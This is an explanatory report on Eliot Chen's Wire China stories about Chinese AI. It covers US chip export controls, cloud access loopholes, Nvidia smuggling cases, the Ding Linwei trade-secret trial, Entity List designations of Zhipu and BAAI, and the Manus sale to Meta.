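# Eliot Chen's reporting on Chinese AI companies and frontier models in The Wire China

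## Who Eliot Chen is and which AI stories are his

Eliot Chen is a journalist who covered Chinese business and politics for The Wire China, a weekly digital magazine about China's economic rise. Between March 2023 and April 2026, he wrote or co-wrote at least ten stories for it about artificial intelligence in China. Seven are about chips: who may sell them to Chinese buyers, how smugglers allegedly move them, and how Chinese firms use their computing power without owning them. One is about an AI company, one is about an engineer on trial for stealing Google's secrets, and only one is mainly about how good Chinese models are. The magazine's pieces on DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese model developers are not necessarily by Chen.

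The background to nearly all of these stories is a rule that the US government published on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips (processors, mostly Nvidia's, that companies use to train and run AI models) and of the machines that make such chips. The government tightened the rule several times, and in 2025 it began to treat parts of the policy as something to bargain with. Chen's first story on the subject appeared five months after the rule was published.

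### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is well behind by late 2026. An open-weight model is one that other people can download and run because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. The licence may set conditions. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI brief on Chinese open-weight models, points out that openness in AI can mean many different things. A developer can, for example, release a model's parameters while keeping its training data private.

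Computing power, or "compute", is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI models. It depends mainly on the number and quality of chips. Chen (2023), in *The AI Lockout*, distinguished between how fast chips calculate and how fast they exchange data, which matters for the US rules. Both speeds are important because today's AI systems don't fit on a single processor, so engineers wire many together.

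Export controls are US rules that require a licence to send certain goods or technology, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. For the chips in the 2022 rule, officials set a presumption that licences for China would be denied, which comes close to a ban. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. A chip can therefore need a licence because of what it is and which country it is going to, or because of who is buying it. The telecoms company Huawei went on the list in 2019, as Noah Berman and Chen recount in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). The Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime, which appear in Chen's stories, are also on it.

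### From research to reporting

Before becoming a journalist, Chen worked as a researcher at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, and at the Human Rights Initiative of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. His Princeton bachelor's thesis on media manipulation and public opinion in China won four awards, including best thesis in the Department of Politics. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, reported that he was joining The Wire China as a staff writer in Toronto, that he speaks Cantonese and Mandarin, and that The Guardian had published his translations.

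AI was one of many subjects Chen covered. He compiled data features for The Wire China on solar manufacturers, Chinese infrastructure projects in Africa and the minerals that green technologies need. An earlier version of his author page at the magazine listed *The AI Lockout* with a profile of the mining company Zijin and a story about the political decline of Wang Qishan, then China's vice president. A later version listed his education-technology story with stories about the troubles of North American miners and a Chinese hacking company whose data had leaked. In July 2024 he shared the byline on an investigation, published jointly with The New York Times, into the jailed financier Xiao Jianhua and the deals of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

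So he approached AI as a reporter on companies and governments, and his stories are strong on the details of who sold what to whom and under which rule. For technical judgements he went to outside specialists, sometimes the same ones over several years. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, explains chip thresholds in both *The AI Lockout* (2023) and *Walling Off China* (2025), and Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, also speaks in both. Reporters on specialist beats ordinarily reuse sources, but this means that when the two articles agree on a technical point, they may be relying on the same expert.

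In April 2026 The Wire China still described Chen as a staff writer. By July it had changed the biographical note under *Walling Off China* to "former staff writer", and by August it had made the same change to his author page.

### The magazine and its methods

David Barboza founded The Wire China after winning two Pulitzer Prizes as Shanghai correspondent of The New York Times, according to Bharat Book's *The Wire China*, a reseller's catalogue entry. An issue usually has a long reported cover story, a data feature called "The Big Picture", an interview and an opinion piece. The issue of 7 September 2025 is typical. The Wire China's newsletter for it, *Walling Off China From America's Best Computer Chip Technology* (2025), lists Berman and Chen's cover story, a data feature on foreign-owned exporters in China, an interview with the writer Dan Wang and an opinion article on China's relations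 with Russia and India. The magazine also publishes "Who's Who" features, which profile the leading figures of an industry.

The menu on The Wire China's home page links to WireScreen, a data platform that offers "corporate risk intelligence" for national security work, legal compliance and due diligence (checking a company before doing business with it). Customers for that kind of data care about blacklists, shell companies and hidden state shareholders, which the magazine also covers regularly. For example, the magazine said Chen's October 2024 story on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC came from a review of ownership records.

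For *The AI Lockout*, Chen interviewed chip analysts, academics and the managers of American supercomputers, and used Nvidia's annual report. The article also describes a computer mall in Hong Kong where Nvidia's best gaming card, which the US rules did not restrict, was on sale for $1,800 to $2,100. Nvidia declined to comment. The magazine later corrected the article's account of research into "decentralized training", or training one model on chips in different places.

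For *Walling Off China*, Berman and Chen instead spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations, many of whom talked only on condition of anonymity. These interviews let them report on private arguments among officials, such as how powerful a chip Nvidia might still sell to China. But much of the account comes from people who had designed the controls, some of whom were watching a new administration loosen them. The named interviews are easier to assess because readers can look up what post each person held and what each has argued elsewhere. An unnamed official's memory of a meeting deserves less confidence unless several people gave the same account, and the article often gives the number ("according to four former officials").

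Much of the material in 2026 came from court cases. The magazine attended a trial in San Francisco for one story and used court documents in another. Chinese social media was another source. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) opens with a video in which the founder of a Beijing start-up incubator shows his followers some of the two hundred Nvidia H200 chips he says have just arrived.

### The ten stories and the proof of authorship

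The Wire China credits its writers on the articles themselves, on its author pages and in its newsletters, and these credits readily identify most of Chen's AI stories. *The AI Lockout* carries his byline, and that week's newsletter, *Nvidia, China and the AI Revolution* (2023), also credits him. The newsletter *Lessons in AI* (2024) credits *Teacher's Pet* (2024) to Matt Dagher-Margosian and Chen. Another newsletter four months later, *Controlling Compute* (2024), names Chen as the reporter of *The Cloud Conundrum* (2024).

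Two stories from late 2024 are a little harder to attribute to Chen. The Wire China printed the summary lines of both *TSMC's Huawei Headache* (2024) and *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* on its list of his articles. The second story matters most for the question of frontier models. Chen also announced it as new on the social network Bluesky on 10 December 2024, in the same form that he used for his other work.

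A summary of the magazine's issue of 25 May 2025 credits Chen with a story on tracking AI chips, though this evidence is second-hand. The story covers a bipartisan bill that would force chipmakers to track where Nvidia's and AMD's processors are, so that nobody can divert them to China.

The Wire China lists *The Moonlighter* (2026) on Chen's author page. The story's web address contains a date in December 2020, which must be a mistake, because the story describes a presentation from November 2023 and a later conviction. In a follow-up, the magazine dated its first report on the trial to February 2026. The follow-up also makes the original story's summary line out of date. That line states that the engineer, Ding Linwei, was convicted of both trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but a court acquitted him of the espionage counts on 20 August 2026. His conviction for stealing documents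 remained.

The remaining story is about smuggling and dates from March 2026. *The Case of Super Micro's Missing Nvidias* (2026), the Wire China newsletter that introduced *Inside Job*, mentions that Chen had written the month before about an operation said to have sent Nvidia chips to China through North Carolina. That story is very probably a Wire China article about two defendants who have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. The article is from the right period and describes a ring that tried to work inside the United States.

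| Date | Story | Named authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2023 | *The AI Lockout* | Chen | China's loss of access to Nvidia's best chips |
| 9 June 2024 | *Teacher's Pet* | Matt Dagher-Margosian, Chen | iFlytek and AI in Chinese education |
| 13 October 2024 | *The Cloud Conundrum* | Chen | Chinese use of advanced chips through cloud services |
| 31 October 2024 | *TSMC's Huawei Headache* | Chen | How TSMC's chips allegedly reached Huawei |
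| 8 December 2024 | *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* | Chen | Chinese models compared with American ones |
| May 2025 | Title unconfirmed | Chen | A US bill to track the location of AI chips |
| 7 September 2025 | *Walling Off China* | Noah Berman, Chen | Origins and loosening of the US chip controls |
| February 2026 | *The Moonlighter* | Chen | The trial of the former Google engineer Ding Linwei |
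| March 2026 | Title unconfirmed | Chen | An alleged ring that smuggled Nvidia chips |
| 26 April 2026 | *Inside Job* | Chen | Alleged smuggling through the server maker Super Micro |

An entry on an author's list proves that Chen worked on a story but doesn't rule out a co-author. Sole authorship is therefore less certain for the TSMC article, the December 2024 article and *The Moonlighter* than for the others.

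The Wire China relies on subscriptions, which started at $19 a month in 2025, and keeps most of its articles behind a paywall. *The AI Lockout* and *Walling Off China* are public in full. For the other eight, only short extracts or summaries are public, usually the summary line and the opening, and in some cases a paragraph in the newsletter. Semafor's *China is catching up to US tech rivals* (2024) also summarizes the December 2024 story in one sentence. Since both full texts are about export controls, Chen's reporting offers much stronger evidence on that subject than on companies and models.

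Some of his other work touches on AI but isn't about it. In February 2025 he and his colleague Rachel Cheung went "frame by frame", as he put it, to identify the business leaders whom Xi Jinping had invited to a meeting. His April 2025 story *Grading Day* assessed Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year plan for advanced industries. A 2025 story on the US blacklisting of a Chinese AI institute and a January 2026 analysis of the AI company Manus clearly fit his beat, but his byline is not confirmed on either.

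Chen's colleagues wrote several of the pieces that deal most directly with Chinese models and the people who build them. Berman wrote the magazine's "Who's Who" of Chinese AI, and Cheung wrote *Surging Chinese AI Models* and the 2026 scorecard on Chinese AI. The magazine also profiled the model developers Zhipu and Moonshot; the search company Baidu; High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek; and Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded the start-up 01.AI. The authorship of these profiles is unconfirmed, and without a byline there is no good reason to credit them to Chen.

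## Whether US controls can limit China's computing power

The people Chen interviewed for his chip stories mostly agree that Chinese AI developers depend on American technology more than they would like, but disagree about how Washington should use that advantage. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China that frontier AI brings military and intelligence advantages, so strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Some people share Sullivan's aim but think too many chips still reach China. They want better enforcement, such as closer checks on buyers, rewards for whistleblowers or chips with built-in location verification. Others would keep Chinese companies as customers by selling them weaker chips or renting them time on good ones. A customer who relies on American suppliers has less reason to build a replacement and more to lose from a cut-off.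 Nvidia, which has an interest in selling more chips, told the magazine that the controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return".

### Chips and the software that runs on them

*The AI Lockout* begins with an August 2022 letter in which the Commerce Department told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 chip to Chinese customers. Nvidia warned that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter. Chen argued that China stood to lose more, and that its losses would go beyond hardware. Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated that 95 percent of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips. Engineers generally programmed these chips with CUDA, a software platform that had cost Nvidia more than $10 billion and works only with its own chips. A lab that switched to a rival chip would therefore have to rewrite much of its code, even if the new chip was just as fast.

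The October 2022 rule set one threshold for how fast a chip calculates and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia quickly released the A800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the A100 but exchanged data a third more slowly. Lennart Heim, a computing-power researcher, told Chen that Nvidia could do the same with later chips, so the rule might not be a deathblow to Chinese AI. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who tracks the world's fastest supercomputers, also expected the controls to slow China's work without stopping it.

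But slower chips cost more to use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied Chinese language models and found that researchers using less efficient Chinese chips cut their training runs short, possibly because they ran out of budget. The manager of Princeton's supercomputers estimated that electricity and cooling make up two thirds of the cost of running a system for three years. So a country stuck with old chips pays more for each calculation, and the extra cost grows with every generation of chips it misses.

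Heim's point about slowed-down chips was true for only a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department also banned the A800 and the H800, a similarly slowed-down version of Nvidia's newer H100.

### Renting instead of buying

The same article mentions another way around the rule. The Financial Times had reported that the blacklisted companies iFlytek and SenseTime were renting time on A100 chips in data centres outside China. This was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. Heim thought renting had an advantage for Washington. "Once you've sold a chip, it's gone," he told Chen, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time.

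*The Cloud Conundrum*, Chen's cover story of October 2024, covered this subject. The Wire China's newsletter introduced it by suggesting that the loophole "might actually be an advantage" that the US could use more actively. Chinese companies have reason to be wary of renting, because they must hand their data to someone else and Chinese law may require official approval before the data leaves the country.

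Threatening to cut off a company's access to rented chips gives limited leverage. If the company has already trained a model on them and downloaded the parameters, it keeps the model after its account is closed. The threat is strongest before or during training, or when the company also needs rented chips to serve its users. To carry it out, the provider must also know who the customer is, which is difficult if the customer rents through a subsidiary or a middleman.

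The practice has grown since Chen wrote about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes investments of more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and expects much of the capacity to serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, Chinese developers have begun negotiating for access to systems built on Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre platform. For these companies, the rule affects where the best chips are located more than whether they can use them.

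Congress has tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a first version in 2024 and had passed a revised one by May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Industry groups and foreign governments object to such broad power over a service that crosses borders.

### How Taiwanese chips reached Huawei

In *The AI Lockout*, Chen noted that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and that the new controls barred TSMC from making its advanced chips. Analysts told him that China might need a decade to build a factory as good as TSMC's. *TSMC's Huawei Headache* is about how TSMC's chips allegedly reached Huawei anyway. TSMC has only about 500 customers, according to The Wire China, so it had fairly few buyers to watch.

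The suspected intermediary was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The Peninsula reported that two people familiar with the matter said the chips had gone to Huawei through Sophgo. TrendForce reported that Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. It also relayed a Chinese report that traced ownership of more than 20 percent of Sophgo, through several layers of shareholders, to a co-founder of the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain.

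*Did Huawei just outsmart US sanctions?* (Gülen, 2025) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that Huawei obtained about two million TSMC-made dies through shell companies. These dies, each a single piece of silicon, do the calculating in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. TSMC stopped the shipments when it discovered the scheme. If the estimate is right, it weakens a common argument against the controls, that they have pushed China into making its own chips, because many of the Ascend processors that seem to support this argument contained silicon from Taiwan.

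### Chips that report where they are

*To Track or Not to Track*, Chen's May 2025 story about tracking AI chips, opens with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, telling reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling his company's AI chips to China. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had published a report on such smuggling two months earlier. He later told The Wire China that within an hour Nvidia had asked him for a meeting, and that only a "totally uninformed" person could believe the company's account.

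Eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill that the story covers, in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One possible way to verify a chip's location is to time signals between it and servers at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because networks can be slow for many reasons.

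Nvidia objects to back doors and kill switches in its chips. The bill's supporters reply, in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill forbids both, but the clause they quote only prevents the act from being read as requiring a kill switch and does not prohibit one. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the bill was not a workable solution and could do more harm than good. By contrast, an expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* believes that location checks could make smuggling negligible, and points to reports that Nvidia has already built the capability.

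The bill was still pending in June 2026. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that a group of companies had by then written in support of it and disputed the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad. This bill and the one on remote access will lapse unless Congress passes them before a new Congress sits in January 2027.

### From security policy to bargaining

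*Walling Off China* covers six years of policy, starting with the blacklisting of Huawei in 2019. The blacklisting disappointed officials because companies argued that goods made outside the US were not American exports. In 2020 the first Trump administration therefore turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made anywhere if their production depends on American technology. The rule lets the US restrict what a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese company.

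Under Biden, officials who had worked out the idea in think tanks and on a congressional commission applied the rule to AI chips and chipmaking machines for all of China. They disagreed about how strict the limits should be. In 2023 the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly as good as the A800, one person told Berman and Chen, but the White House and three other agencies refused. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, said that the more American chips there are in the world, the more likely some are to reach China, but that tight limits leave markets that Chinese companies could fill.

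Nvidia appears to have coped well with the controls, judging by the article's figures. Its revenue from China almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, even as China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent. Its total revenue must therefore have grown nearly fivefold, so growth elsewhere far outweighed what the controls cost it.

The second Trump administration treated controls differently. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software in response to China's limits on rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. In August it dropped its recent ban on Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two AI chips for the Chinese market, in return for 15 percent of the sales revenue. Berman and Chen add that the government had not yet written this arrangement into any rule, and that Nvidia's finance chief said the company could ship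 some H20s without paying the government a share.

Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy in the White House under Trump and Biden, said the US had given China a bridge from its present shortage to its goal of self-reliance. An unnamed Trump official replied that the H20 had needed no licence under Biden and now needed one. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, dismissed the military justification for the controls altogether and said their real purpose was economic competition. His view contradicts the reason governments had given for the controls since 2022.

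The most concrete dispute was about Nvidia's planned B300. Trump had suggested that he might allow a version with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Heim said that even at half its performance, the chip would beat the H100. Saif Khan, who helped design Biden's controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to cancelling the policy, because Chinese companies could buy more chips to make up for the lower performance. Dongarra made the same technical point in 2023 to explain why slower chips would not stop China.

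### The smuggling cases

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that smuggled H100s and H200s there. Chen reported on the case in March 2026.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the value of the chips they exported or tried to export at at least $160 million. Two other defendants, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, are accused of conspiracy. They deny the charges and face trial in Houston.

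The $160 million was the price of about 7,000 chips. Heim told The Wire China that such schemes could hardly supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier developers need, though research institutes or military users might make do with fewer. Nvidia said that nobody could sensibly build a data centre from smuggled parts, and that China's military had plenty of domestic chips. Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether the seller, the computer maker Lenovo, should have checked its customer more carefully. Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of anything, and the company says the customer deceived it.

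*Inside Job* concerns a much bigger case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 at the men's direction. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

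Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public. Super Micro is not a defendant. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over related exports (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

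*Inside Job* states in its summary line that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the front company. The front company's purchases were $2.5 billion, which implies that Super Micro's revenue was about $50 billion. The share would be one in 16 if revenue was $40 billion and one in 24 if it was $60 billion. The choice of period therefore matters, because a company's financial years need not match the calendar years in an indictment. The figure also covers everything the front company bought, which may be more than what reached China. Prosecutors specify $510 million for spring 2025, about a fifth of the purchases.

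At the Houston price, $2.5 billion would buy about 109,000 chips and $510 million about 22,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because a server contains other costly parts and some of these servers held B200s, a newer and more expensive chip. Still, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put China's total capacity for 2025 at about 200,000 advanced chips. This one alleged scheme may therefore have added the equivalent of a substantial fraction of a year's domestic output to China's supply, with better chips than China makes. It also involved complete servers, which weakens Nvidia's point about smuggled parts.

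People draw opposite lessons from such cases. The FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, called the Super Micro indictment a major success for law enforcement, but also evidence of how much China will pay to catch up. At least 30 percent of the staff who work on export policy and licences at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for the controls, had left by September 2025. Heim doubts that the government could stop all smuggling at a reasonable cost. Huang's claim that there is "no evidence" is no longer tenable after two guilty pleas.

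### Chip sales and computing power in 2026

On 13 January 2026 the bureau turned Trump's announcement about the H200 into a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that the bureau moved away from presuming it would refuse licences for the H200 and comparable chips. The more powerful Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, remained restricted.

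The administration then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May Nvidia had sold them none because Beijing objected. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports this as a sign that the US is out of China's AI chip market. Because Beijing can refuse to allow the purchases, selling chips to China may not keep it dependent on them. Chinese developers' interest in renting Rubin systems suggests that China may rely on US chips in the cloud for longer than on those it buys.

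Estimates published outside Chen's reporting put China far behind the US in computing power. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much as the US in 2026, and takes this as a sign that the controls are working. King adds that even a modest share of America's cloud capacity could increase China's total by more than 60 percent. A 60 percent increase would be a large gain for Chinese developers, but would still leave China below 8 percent of the American level. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the US controls more than 70 percent of the computing power deployed worldwide. This estimate is not entirely separate from Chen's reporting, because SemiAnalysis' president was one of the experts in *Walling Off China*.

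The difference in chip quality also matters. David Feith, whom Trump dismissed from the National Security Council in April 2025, argues that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as China's and that the gap is growing. Feith favours strict controls, but reports from China also suggest a shortage. *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) found that the Chinese government had begun to intervene in how the output of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, was distributed, to give Huawei priority.

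In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argues the opposite, that the controls only pushed China to build its own AI industry. They may well have done so, but Chinese developers can still run short of chips while their government builds up domestic chipmakers. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies have adapted, such as by processing many users' requests together so that each chip does more useful work. King's figure leaves out these gains because it counts only the hardware. American policy also cannot explain the whole gap in 2026, because Beijing was turning away chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

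## Chinese AI companies, their money and their people

The Chinese government can create customers for AI companies as well as turn away their chips. Chen and Dagher-Margosian's *Teacher's Pet* is about iFlytek, an AI company that prospered after Beijing cracked down on private tutoring. It is one of several stories in The Wire China that bear on a long-running dispute about whether China's AI companies are private competitors or instruments of the state. Only some of these stories are confirmed as Chen's.

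### iFlytek and the tutoring ban

The Wire China recounts that iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, presented a new learning tablet in Beijing on 15 July 2021. Later that month, a government crackdown on private tutoring brought down companies such as New Oriental, but parents still wanted help for their children, and the crackdown did not cover tablets. The magazine's newsletter put the argument strongly, saying that Beijing had banned private tutoring and "replaced it with AI".

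The sales figures only partly fit this. Caixin Global's *Are AI-Powered Learning Gadgets Ready* (2024) reports that sales of AI learning tablets rose by 90.2 percent in early 2023, with iFlytek among the leading brands. That was well over a year after the ban, and Caixin attributes the demand to the arrival of ChatGPT as well as to the loss of tutors. The story's opening also doesn't settle whether Liu knew what was coming or was just lucky. Either way, iFlytek made money from a government policy without the government having to own or direct the company.

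### The Google engineer with a company in Beijing

For *The Moonlighter*, Chen went to San Francisco to watch the trial of Ding Linwei, a Google software engineer who had secretly started a company in China. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into a single supercomputer. According to The Wire China, he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that this method stripped out the labels its monitoring software checks for. By December 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. The government said 2,425 of them contained a total of 105 trade secrets.

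The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google wanted some of these designs to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have an even stronger reason to want alternatives.

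Ding's first uploads date from May 2022. That month he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which soon offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan ($14,000) a month. They planned a business to build AI supercomputers, but IDG Capital, Sequoia's Chinese arm and Sinovation Ventures all declined to invest. Sinovation wanted more detail on how it would work. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and won a place at MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator. Prosecutors said he had set up a fake email account in the name of a Google vice president to write his own reference. While he was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices.

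In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's demo day, and proposed on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" the platform he said he had built at Google. Someone told Google about the presentation, and the FBI searched his house in January 2024, a day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. By February 2025 they had raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. His lawyers said he had taken notes for his own career and, like many engineers in Silicon Valley, had started a company before leaving his job. They pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anybody could rebuild Google's system from the documents. On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on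 all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government. They had some evidence. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had offered to invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan and provide computing power if MiraclePlus's founder also took part. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But he made these contacts in the autumn and winter of 2023, after the thefts, which the Justice Department dates to between May 2022 and April 2023.

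Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage in August because he found the evidence insufficient. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria wrote that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to work for the government and that nothing indicated Ding meant to hand secrets to officials. By late 2023, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

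Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He will then serve two years of supervised release and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

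In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus investment vehicles. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are somewhat at odds with the trial, where prosecutors had described MiraclePlus as one of the parties Ding deceived. But the slide about replicating Google's platform appeared on MiraclePlus's own stage, and the incubator published an admiring summary of the pitch the next day.

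### Two blacklistings in 2025

The government needs much less evidence to put an organisation on the Entity List. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee drawn from several departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

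On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, a developer of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and nine related companies to its Entity List. The Wire China profiled Zhipu soon afterwards as the "oldest and largest" of China's AI unicorns, or private companies worth at least $1 billion. The department said it listed the ten companies because they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Its notice did not describe a particular contract, product or military customer.

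Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. Its statement, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full, also said the company had grown out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The previous May, Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul. The listing is stricter than most because it also covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Zhipu still attracted investors and went public in Hong Kong a year later.

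The US government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, to the list in March 2025, along with about 80 other organisations. In an explanation quoted in Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control* (2025), the government said BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

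BAAI replied that it was "shocked" that the US Entity List now included "a private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Cheng's (2025) *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* reports that BAAI also said its research was open to the public and that it took part in international talks on AI safety.

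The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) argues that adding BAAI to the Entity List will make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. The argument is plausible, since BAAI's annual conference brings together the heads of rival Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and its former chairman Zhang Hongjiang is a prominent supporter of AI regulation. But the Entity List restricts exports and doesn't forbid Americans to talk to BAAI's researchers, so most of the damage would come from universities and companies that avoid BAAI as a precaution.

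BAAI's claim to be private is hard to accept. The Wire China's own profiles of Chinese AI leaders, as summarized in WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), describe the institute as a "state-controlled" nonprofit. That doesn't prove the military allegation, which is based on evidence the government has not published.

### Manus and the limits of leaving China

Manus is a start-up that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. It became famous in March 2025 and raised $75 million the next month in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm, according to Caixin Global's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025). In July it moved its Chinese team to Singapore. By December it had agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion.

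The Wire China analysed the deal in January 2026, when the United States seemed to have gained a talented team that China had educated. Some Chinese commentators accused Manus of running away. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) explains that Beijing was alarmed because other founders might also use China's engineers and public support to build a company and then take it to America.

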